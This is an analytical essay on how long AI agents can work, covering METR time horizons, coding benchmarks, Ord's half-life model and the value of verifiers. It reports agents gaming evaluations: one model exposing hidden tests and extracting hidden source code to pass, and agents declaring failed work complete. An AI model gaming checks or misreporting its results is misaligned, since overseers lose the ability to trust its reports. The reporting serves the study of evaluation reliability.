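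On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, which includes recent models, the top four entries passed only 14% to 16% of checkpoints under strict scoring, which reruns all earlier tests. GPT-6 Astra at a high effort setting and Claude Opus 5.5 at a medium one had similar strict scores (16% and 14%), but Astra's code was less eroded (0.56 against 0.70) and less verbose (0.16 against 0.35). Astra also cost about four times as much per checkpoint. Agents with similar test results can therefore leave quite different code for whoever works on it next.

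### Private company code

*Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, September 2026) reported results on private code that no model could have memorised from the public internet. Specific Labs licensed the code from working companies, including an event-planning service with more than 200,000 users, and turned ten pieces of work by their engineers into tasks. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted each task eight times, for a total of 640 runs.

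In one task, invoices are going out without tax. The agent has to work out which businesses set their own rate, which rely on an outside tax service and which charge nothing, then exempt certain customers and file each sale afterwards. Many details are not in the instructions, so the agent has to find them in the code and in connected services.

Claude Fable 5.1 came first, succeeding in 31 of 80 runs (38.8%). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 27 (33.8%). These figures are imprecise because there were only ten tasks. If success depended entirely on the task, eight runs at one task would be no more informative than one, and the margin of error on the best score would be about 30 percentage points either way. Specific Labs also chose the companies, the tasks and the tests, and outsiders cannot inspect the private code. It does not report how long the tasks take people, so they may be much shorter than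 a MirrorCode rebuild. The low scores are evidence that agents have trouble with a company's own rules, but they provide little evidence about task length.

### Which long tasks agents finish

The table lists the tests that report complete successes and what the agent could check its work against in each one. FrontierSWE is missing because it gives partial credit.

| Test | Work | What the agent could check against | Best rate of complete success |
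|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | rebuild a program | the original program and about two thirds of the tests | 56% |
| ProgramBench | rebuild a program | the original program, no tests | about 0.5% |
| Multi-step SWE | extend, speed up or move its own code in steps | specifications or original code, often with sample tests | 18.5% |
| Real-SWE | change a company's product | existing code and connected services | 38.8% |

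The rates come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the tests by difficulty. Still, agents now finish some work that would take a person weeks, mostly rebuilding small and medium-sized programs when they have the original and can see many tests. They also do comparatively well when they can measure success directly. In *Multi-step SWE*, Fable 5.1 completed 45.8% of its attempts at making existing libraries faster without changing their output. Agents seldom complete the largest rebuilds or develop a program of their own through several versions. No model succeeded in more than 8.8% of its attempts at the version-upgrade tasks.

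Agents rarely failed because they ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps in *Multi-step SWE* ended within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem, and in another 26% it named specific faults and stopped anyway. When the same model attempted the same step, sessions that passed and sessions that failed lasted about equally long, so the length of a run barely helps predict whether it succeeded.

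Early stopping also suggests that these tests may understate what agents can do in a harness that makes them keep working. Carlini's loop restarted his agents whether or not they thought they had finished, and Harness-of-Harness gained most of its points by making agents plan and test again. But sending an agent back to work helps only if something can show it what is wrong.

Zeng and colleagues found that failing agents usually relied on the sample tests or tests they had written themselves. One agent reversed the order of two inputs in an email command to match its own test, although the official standard in its workspace gave the correct order. Agents that passed the same steps tended to compare their work with something independent. In one task, two agents each upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how the application answered two web requests. One of them compared the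 new version with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade, while the other did not and failed.

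## Does splitting a project up make it a shorter task?

Where agents have finished work that would take people weeks, something could usually tell them, piece by piece, whether they had got it right. This invites an argument for disregarding such projects as evidence about long tasks:

1. A person, a harness or the agents themselves cut the project into parts that would each take a person a few hours at most.
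2. A verifier checks every part, and an agent redoes a part until it passes.
3. Finishing a project made of checked parts takes no more ability than finishing one part.
4. A two-week run therefore shows only that the agent can do short tasks many times over.

The first two premises fit some of the runs well. Carlini's sessions averaged at most 2.7 hours, and Sumner's workflows handed out Bun's source code file by file. The argument depends on the third premise, which is plainly true of a thousand separate mathematics problems. But a program's quality is limited by how well the work is divided and checked, and by how well the finished parts work together.

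The usual reply is that people do long projects in parts too. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a blog post from early 2026 by a METR employee, describes most software projects of many person-months as really being collections of few-week tasks. If agents' projects don't count as long tasks because they can be divided, neither does most of the large software that people have written.

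The post's author thinks longer tasks are easier to divide. Splitting up the steps of a one-hour repair would go badly, because each step depends on the one before. A simple browser game that takes a day has recognisable parts, but whoever writes the game's rules soon needs to know how it draws its graphics. A month-long project divides fairly well, and may even go better with a design document and a list of tickets.

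Someone still has to divide the project, and the author guesses that dividing a six-month project into parts precise enough for people who don't know the whole to build might itself be a two-month task. A run is therefore much stronger evidence that agents can handle longer tasks if they worked out the division themselves than if it came from a person or from the structure of an existing program.

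METR's tests provide little evidence about this skill. The tasks in its main suite are self-contained and the agent never consults a person while doing them, whereas most months-long work involves collaboration. According to METR's January note, there is therefore no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a project with a manager's normal feedback or entirely alone. One of the blog author's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. By that measure, a project that divides cleanly would count as short even if it took many hours of labour.

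### The half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, asks why an agent that can do a day's work can't finish two days' work by doing that twice. He answers that an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

In his model, an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of task length, however far it has already got. Its chance of completing a task of length t is

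P = 2^(−t/h)

where h, the half-life, is the agent's 50% time horizon. Each additional stretch of length h halves the chance. This pattern would arise if a task were a long chain of small steps, each with the same independent chance of failure, and the agent had to get all of them right. How one cuts the chain makes no difference. One sixty-minute task and six ten-minute tasks have the same chance of success, so dividing the work gains nothing unless someone or something checks the parts.

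Ord's evidence was METR's first set of results. His curve, which has one adjustable number, fitted them about as well as METR's own curve, which has two, though he compared them without a formal statistical test. His model also implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The prediction fits other AI models less well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts about three times.

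In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data in which the risk of failure falls as the agent gets further into a task. The formula becomes P = 2^(−(t/h)^k), where k = 1 gives a constant rate and a lower k gives a falling one. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, so with the same 50% horizon, people would do better than agents on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

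The risk of failure may only appear to fall with time because some tasks have longer half-lives than others. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour, the other half have a half-life of sixteen hours, and the risk is constant within every task. The average success rate is then 73% on one-hour tasks and 25% on sixteen-hour tasks. A single half-life that matched the first figure would predict less than 1% for the second, so the risk seems to fall. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved a stronger version, that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data can't rule out a risk that rises during a task, however precise the measurements.

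Zhao then used METR's repeated attempts at the same tasks to test whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results were evidence against a falling or constant risk. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The analysis rests on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao reports checking the proofs. Nobody has yet established whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

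### Thirty hours in thirty parts

The half-life model is still useful for seeing what a verifier contributes. If an agent has a half-life of four hours, its chance of completing a thirty-hour project in one attempt is 2^(−7.5), or 0.55%. If it does the project as thirty one-hour parts, it gets each part right 84% of the time, and without checks its chance of getting all thirty right is again 0.55%.

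If a perfect verifier checks each part, the agent repeats the part until it is right, which takes about 1.2 attempts on average. The whole project then takes about 36 of these attempts. If the verifier checks only the finished project, the agent needs an average of 181 attempts, each taking thirty hours of work.

Now suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong parts. Of every 100 attempts at a part, 84 are right and 16 are wrong, and the verifier accepts 1.6 of the wrong ones. About 98% of the accepted parts are therefore right, and the chance that all thirty are right is 57%. The table shows these results and those for the falling rate.

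| How the agent does the thirty hours | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at the whole | 0.55% | 9.8% |
| Thirty parts, no checks | 0.55% | 0.01% |
| Thirty parts, perfect verifier | 100% | 100% |
| Thirty parts, verifier accepts 10% of wrong parts | 57% | 35% |

If the risk is highest at the start of a task, splitting the project into thirty tasks without checking the work makes it much riskier, because the agent goes through the risky start thirty times.

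Making the parts smaller hardly helps. With a constant failure rate and the same imperfect verifier, a project split into sixty half-hour parts succeeds 58% of the time. The share of wrong parts that get through matters much more. When the parts are very small, a verifier that misses one wrong part in ten has about the same effect as a half-life ten times as long. Longer projects need proportionally better verifiers. A 300-hour project would succeed only 0.4% of the time with this verifier. To bring the chance back to 57%, the verifier would have to miss just 1% of wrong parts.

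The calculation also assumes that a second attempt has the same chance as the first. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, who found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures. If the attempts were independent, that figure would have been about 60%. In the extreme case, the agent always gets some parts right and always gets the others wrong, so the 84% is the share of parts it can do at all, and it would get stuck on about five of the thirty. Even with a perfect verifier, it would finish only if it could do all thirty, which has a 0.55% chance. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and the independent one, so retrying helps less than the table suggests. A stuck agent may need a new way of dividing the work, as Carlini's agents did with the Linux kernel.

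Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, also found that the time a task takes a person is an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. Thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Cutting a day's work into half-hour jobs should therefore make each job much easier, but cutting those jobs further would help little.

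### Independence, division and joining

The calculation assumes that the parts are independent, that a good way to divide the project is known in advance, and that joining the parts reveals no new faults. Each assumption failed to some degree in one of the three documented projects.

**Independent parts.** Sumner's agents could translate Bun's files separately because each had its original to compare with. But parts of the Zig code had circular dependencies, which Sumner had to remove before he could split the Rust version into about 100 crates. A change he made just before the port did not remove them all, so two more workflows had to work out where the affected code belonged and move it. The roughly 16,000 compiler errors appeared only after that. The agents could deal with them because the errors gave them a list of work. In a project without such a list, the same dependency problems might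 have stayed hidden until users found them.

Cursor first let its agents coordinate themselves because, as Lin put it, "the right division of work isn't obvious at the start" of a large project. It tried several designs before its planner agents could keep dividing the work as it changed, and people still set the browser's main streams of work. The browser is better evidence than the Bun port that agents can divide a large project, because the port took most of its division from the Zig files. But outside reviewers criticised the browser's design more than any other project's, so the agents only partly succeeded in dividing the work.

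The calculation assumes that joining correct parts creates no faults, but Carlini had to search for pairs of kernel files that worked separately and failed together. A kernel of 2,844 C files has about four million possible pairs, and checking each file by itself cannot detect faults that appear only when two files are combined. His agents' new features also kept breaking old ones, whereas the calculation assumes that a correct part stays correct. Rerunning every earlier test after each change catches some of this damage, but takes more computation as the project grows.

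A small example of the same problem appeared in Bun after all its tests had passed. The Zig version converted the colour codes in a message before inserting a package's name, but the Rust version converted them afterwards. When the name was a clickable link, the link's last character ran into the next colour code, and the program printed "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt". Sumner counts this among the 19 known faults the port introduced.

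The arithmetic also assumes that an hour's work cut out of a project is no harder than a separate one-hour task. Zhao points out that METR's data can't test this, because METR never observes the same task at several lengths. The assumption probably underestimates the difficulty of late parts, since an agent starting part twenty has to understand the work done in the previous nineteen.

### Which projects qualify

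The argument from splitting works best for projects that already have a division into parts, a strict verifier and a reference for the finished whole. Ports such as Bun's have all three. A clone of an existing program has the reference, and it has a strict verifier if the agent can see many tests. A C compiler has published test suites and a textbook division into stages, though Carlini still needed GCC as a reference for the kernel. The Fermat proof may come closest to the ideal, because Lean checks every step and how the steps fit together.

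Lattner made a similar distinction after reviewing the C compiler. He expects AI to take over manual rewriting and translation, while design and judgement become more important. The METR employee estimates in the blog post that agents already had a time horizon of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software tasks in early 2026. METR's own tasks are less precisely specified, and its estimate for the best model at the time was about twelve hours on those.

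Splitting up a project does not make it a shorter task if its goals are unclear. If nobody has decided what a new product should do, nobody can write tests for its parts, and any tests the agent writes will confirm its own guesses. In OpenAI's five-month project, the engineers set the goals themselves by turning users' comments into acceptance criteria.

A project without an existing reference is harder to check as a whole, even when its goal is clear. FastRender's agents had the official web standards, but Terzian thinks they based the browser's central loop on a misreading of them.

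Slow feedback removes the advantage of quick retries. If each of the 36 attempts in the example needed a week of use by real customers to judge, and each part had to wait for the one before, the project would take about eight months. For METR's 2025 paper, researchers read a sample of failed runs, about half of which were by a version of GPT-4, and noticed that agents struggled where there was no clear feedback or where they had to seek out information themselves. Those models are long superseded, but Specific Labs found much the same weakness in September 2026, when agents had to work out a company's tax rules from its code.

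## How much do the reported runs count against a day-long ceiling?

People who doubt that agents can work reliably beyond about a day make different claims. The strictest is that agents cannot finish a task that would take a skilled person longer than a working day. A milder one is that they sometimes can, but too rarely for anyone to depend on them. Other sceptics accept that agents finish long tasks that have a clear goal and automatic checks, but doubt they can do the same with ordinary work, which often has neither. A long run can refute one of these claims while giving little evidence against the other two.

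### Can agents finish such a task at all?

Few people who follow the field closely still say that agents cannot finish a task longer than a working day, but some views come close. One is that METR's time horizon measures the longest task a model can complete. Another is the prediction by Terzian, the Servo maintainer who criticised Cursor's browser, that unsupervised agents will never produce complex software.

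One genuine success would refute the claim of a day-long ceiling, even after many failed attempts. Whether a run counts depends on how long the task would have taken a person and whether a person did the difficult part. Anthropic disclosed neither for Sonnet 4.5's chat application, so its thirty hours of running time do not count against the claim. The Bun port is a doubtful counterexample too, because Sumner steered it closely and METR would count much of it as many short tasks.

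The best counterexample is gotree, a MirrorCode program that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt almost perfectly without human help. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of how long a person would need is 80 hours. That estimate is untested, but it would have to be ten times too high for the task to fit into one working day. The agent could consult the original program and may have remembered parts of it from training, so the result might only show that agents can finish certain kinds of long tasks. It would still count against the claim that they can't finish any.

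OpenAI claims more than this for its own agents. In September 2026, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement describes no task of that length, and "under human direction" could mean light or heavy supervision. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Logs of those interventions would show whether researchers were answering small questions or saving tasks that would otherwise have failed.

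### How often do they succeed?

METR's chart drew early criticism over reliability. In the 2025 piece *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought it odd to rate an AI system by the length of the problems it gets right only half the time.

A single successful run is weak evidence of reliability unless the developer reports how many times it tried, which no developer did in the 2025 launches. If the first and only attempt succeeded, that result is ten times as likely with an agent that has a 50% chance of success as with one that has a 5% chance, but every undisclosed failure weakens the evidence for the more reliable agent. Human steering also matters, because an agent that succeeds nine times in ten with a person watching might succeed far less often alone.

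METR does count failures. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, and Lee gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please, reports that a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, or two working days, although METR cautioned that measurements at that level are noisy. At a 50% success rate, METR's estimates have therefore passed the working day.

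In METR's measurements, no model had reached a day-long horizon at an 80% success rate by the spring of 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models had. Mythos Preview, the best model measured that spring, had an 80% horizon of about four hours, or half a working day.

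An important weakness of these numbers is that METR's tests become unreliable at about the length where the supposed ceiling begins. METR (2026) noted in its February 2026 progress report that the tasks behind its original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the data no longer limit the upper end of the fitted curve. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that removing or adding one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, which he remembered as fourteen and a half hours, to eight or to twenty. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. The shortage of long tasks would have been one possible explanation if the measured horizons had flattened at around a day, and it also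 makes the sharp rise of early 2026 hard to interpret.

Cheating made the next measurement less reliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code it had added that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR warned that the result depends heavily on how it detects and treats such attempts. Counting them as failures lowers the horizon, counting them as successes raises it, and leaving them out changes the mix of tasks that remain. Developers' own reports of long runs have the same problem and receive less scrutiny, because a program that passes its tests for the wrong reason looks like a success until someone checks.

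METR moved away from a single number for some of its later work. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and chose five tasks, emphasising difficult, long-horizon work. (Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR signed off on the final text.) On 20 November 2026, METR replaced its old chart with one that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, with no sign in that account of growth stopping at a day. The title of METR's update describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

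### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR lists several ways its tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin quotes the list in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task, which rules out many that call for judgement. The agent never has to coordinate with other agents, rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and rarely faces a heavy penalty for a mistake. Witkin concludes that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The list doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because success on these tasks is still some evidence, though weaker, about ordinary work.

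Long tasks can be neatly specified. In one that Marcus describes, the programmer writes functions that process payments and avoid duplicates when payments arrive from different time zones and in different currencies. The task took human experts almost 24 hours on average, and its specification runs to 3,000 words. In a company, an engineer might have to learn most of those details by asking colleagues. Lee similarly points out that real tasks connect to other tasks, goals change along the way, and people can disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well.

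A successful run on a well-defined project shows that agents can do long work of that kind. The C compiler, the Rust version of Bun and the Fermat proof all had goals settled long before the runs began, so they don't disprove a day-long ceiling on ordinary work. The chat application was the closest to an ordinary product among the 2025 launches, but outsiders have neither its prompt nor any evidence that people used it.

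The best public evidence on ordinary work comes from researchers at AI companies who give their own tasks to agents. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. These are research tasks inside one company, so they are not typical of all work. But the researchers chose them because they needed them done, and nobody designed them to be easy to score.

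The rates vary widely with the kind of work:

| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run and serve models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and for environments come from iXBT. The bottom row gives the most reason to doubt that the showcases are typical, because it covers programming, where agents have made their most impressive runs. The agents wrote the compiler and the browser from scratch, while an engineer who changes a company's serving system has to work with what other people have already built.

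OpenAI also found that work that appeared complete could contain mistakes that took substantial human correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Still, Infobae's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) says that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. An agent that fails half the time can be worth having if someone who knows the subject checks its work and it can easily try again, but it is much less useful for a job that has to run unattended for a week.

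### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He accepts that METR's chart may be correct for the tasks it measures, but objects to people reading it as a measure of real work.

Naam compares two ways of estimating an 80% time horizon. The first uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Among the models METR has measured, about five extra points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon, so a model's score can be used to estimate a horizon that METR has not measured. The second uses companies' records of how often their agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. Google's data gives an 80% horizon of about nine minutes. For OpenAI, Naam gets 16 minutes, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents'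 tools.

The benchmark estimates are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, which puts them at roughly six and nine hours. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, so the gap is widening. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has published less.

Part of the gap may come from how task length is measured. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applied, the gaps would shrink to about four and three times, but it is unclear whether it does. OpenAI's task lengths are estimates too, and its September post does not say how well the imagined person knows the code.

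The internal figures also depend on which tasks are included and how they are judged. In September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Those may well be the messy ones, in which case the published rates are too high. OpenAI has since updated its method. It also warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, success rates would rise with no improvement in the model. They may equally have become more ambitious. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, which would hold the rates down if the tasks also became harder for their length.

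The OpenAI series is also rising, and how fast depends on the success rate used. METR's formula gives rough horizons from the percentages if all tasks in a group are assigned one length near the middle of its range, about 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 for the longer. The last two rows below are calculated this way and are not OpenAI's figures.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
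| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the four months that Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. The implied 80% horizon hardly moved, which fits Naam's account, but it is extrapolated to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups. Worse results on long tasks can also make agents appear more reliable on short ones. If the agents had finished 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the fitted curve would have been steeper and the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes. The success rate on tasks of ten to thirty minutes over the same months would be a much better test of whether reliability has stalled.

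Naam's claim about the level is better supported. OpenAI's October figures imply a 50% horizon of only a little over two hours, compared with 12 or more for the models METR measured in the spring. An 80% horizon of even an hour would be far short of a working day. On this evidence, Naam is right that agents cannot yet be relied on for a day of ordinary work. The thirty-hour and week-long runs do little to weaken that claim, because their developers either chose tidy projects or disclosed too little to show that the projects were not tidy.

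METR's November update contains similar evidence about work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in Newsroom America's summary, welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised by the results, and said much more work is needed.

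Work can be hard for agents even when a computer can score the result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI agent gives better value for money than a person and above which the person does. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% cut takes people around 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

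Six models each had up to $10,000 to spend on the same problem. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved nothing that held up when checked, while GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, or about 22 hours of human work at METR's rate. The estimate of human effort is very uncertain, partly because contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Still, the contest is scored by a single number, and agents had fallen behind people by the time the budget reached a few days' pay.

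### Will the growth slow down?

The day-long ceiling is also a claim about future growth. Time horizons on METR's tests grew about threefold a year before 2024 and were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026. Some forecasters expect growth to return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because of how companies achieved the recent gains.

The gains came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. At first, reinforcement learning used a small part of the companies' computing power, so they could increase it very quickly. For example, a company that raises reinforcement learning's share of its computing power from 1% to 50% gets a fiftyfold increase without any new computers. After that, the share can at most double, and further growth has to come from buying more computers or using them better.

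A slowdown of this kind would not limit agents to day-long tasks. Lee calculated in April that if horizons doubled only every six or seven months, close to the older pace, agents would reach week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. Nothing in the argument about computing power implies that growth should stop at eight hours.

Ordinary work can be expected to lag because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer. It warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

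Recent events have mostly pushed forecasts the other way. Ajeya Cotra of METR raised her forecast for 2026 ten months before it was due, in the same blog post in which she argued that longer tasks are easier to divide. In a November study of Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research on AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Cotra's interpretation that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

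Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. According to 80,000 Hours, the estimate also covers only kinds of task that are easy to measure. Naam mentions a competing analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. They leave open how much came from AI.

The longest public series for ordinary work is OpenAI's. If its implied 50% horizon kept doubling every five months, it would pass eight hours around mid-2027. This holds only if researchers keep delegating the same kinds of task, and OpenAI warns that those may have changed.
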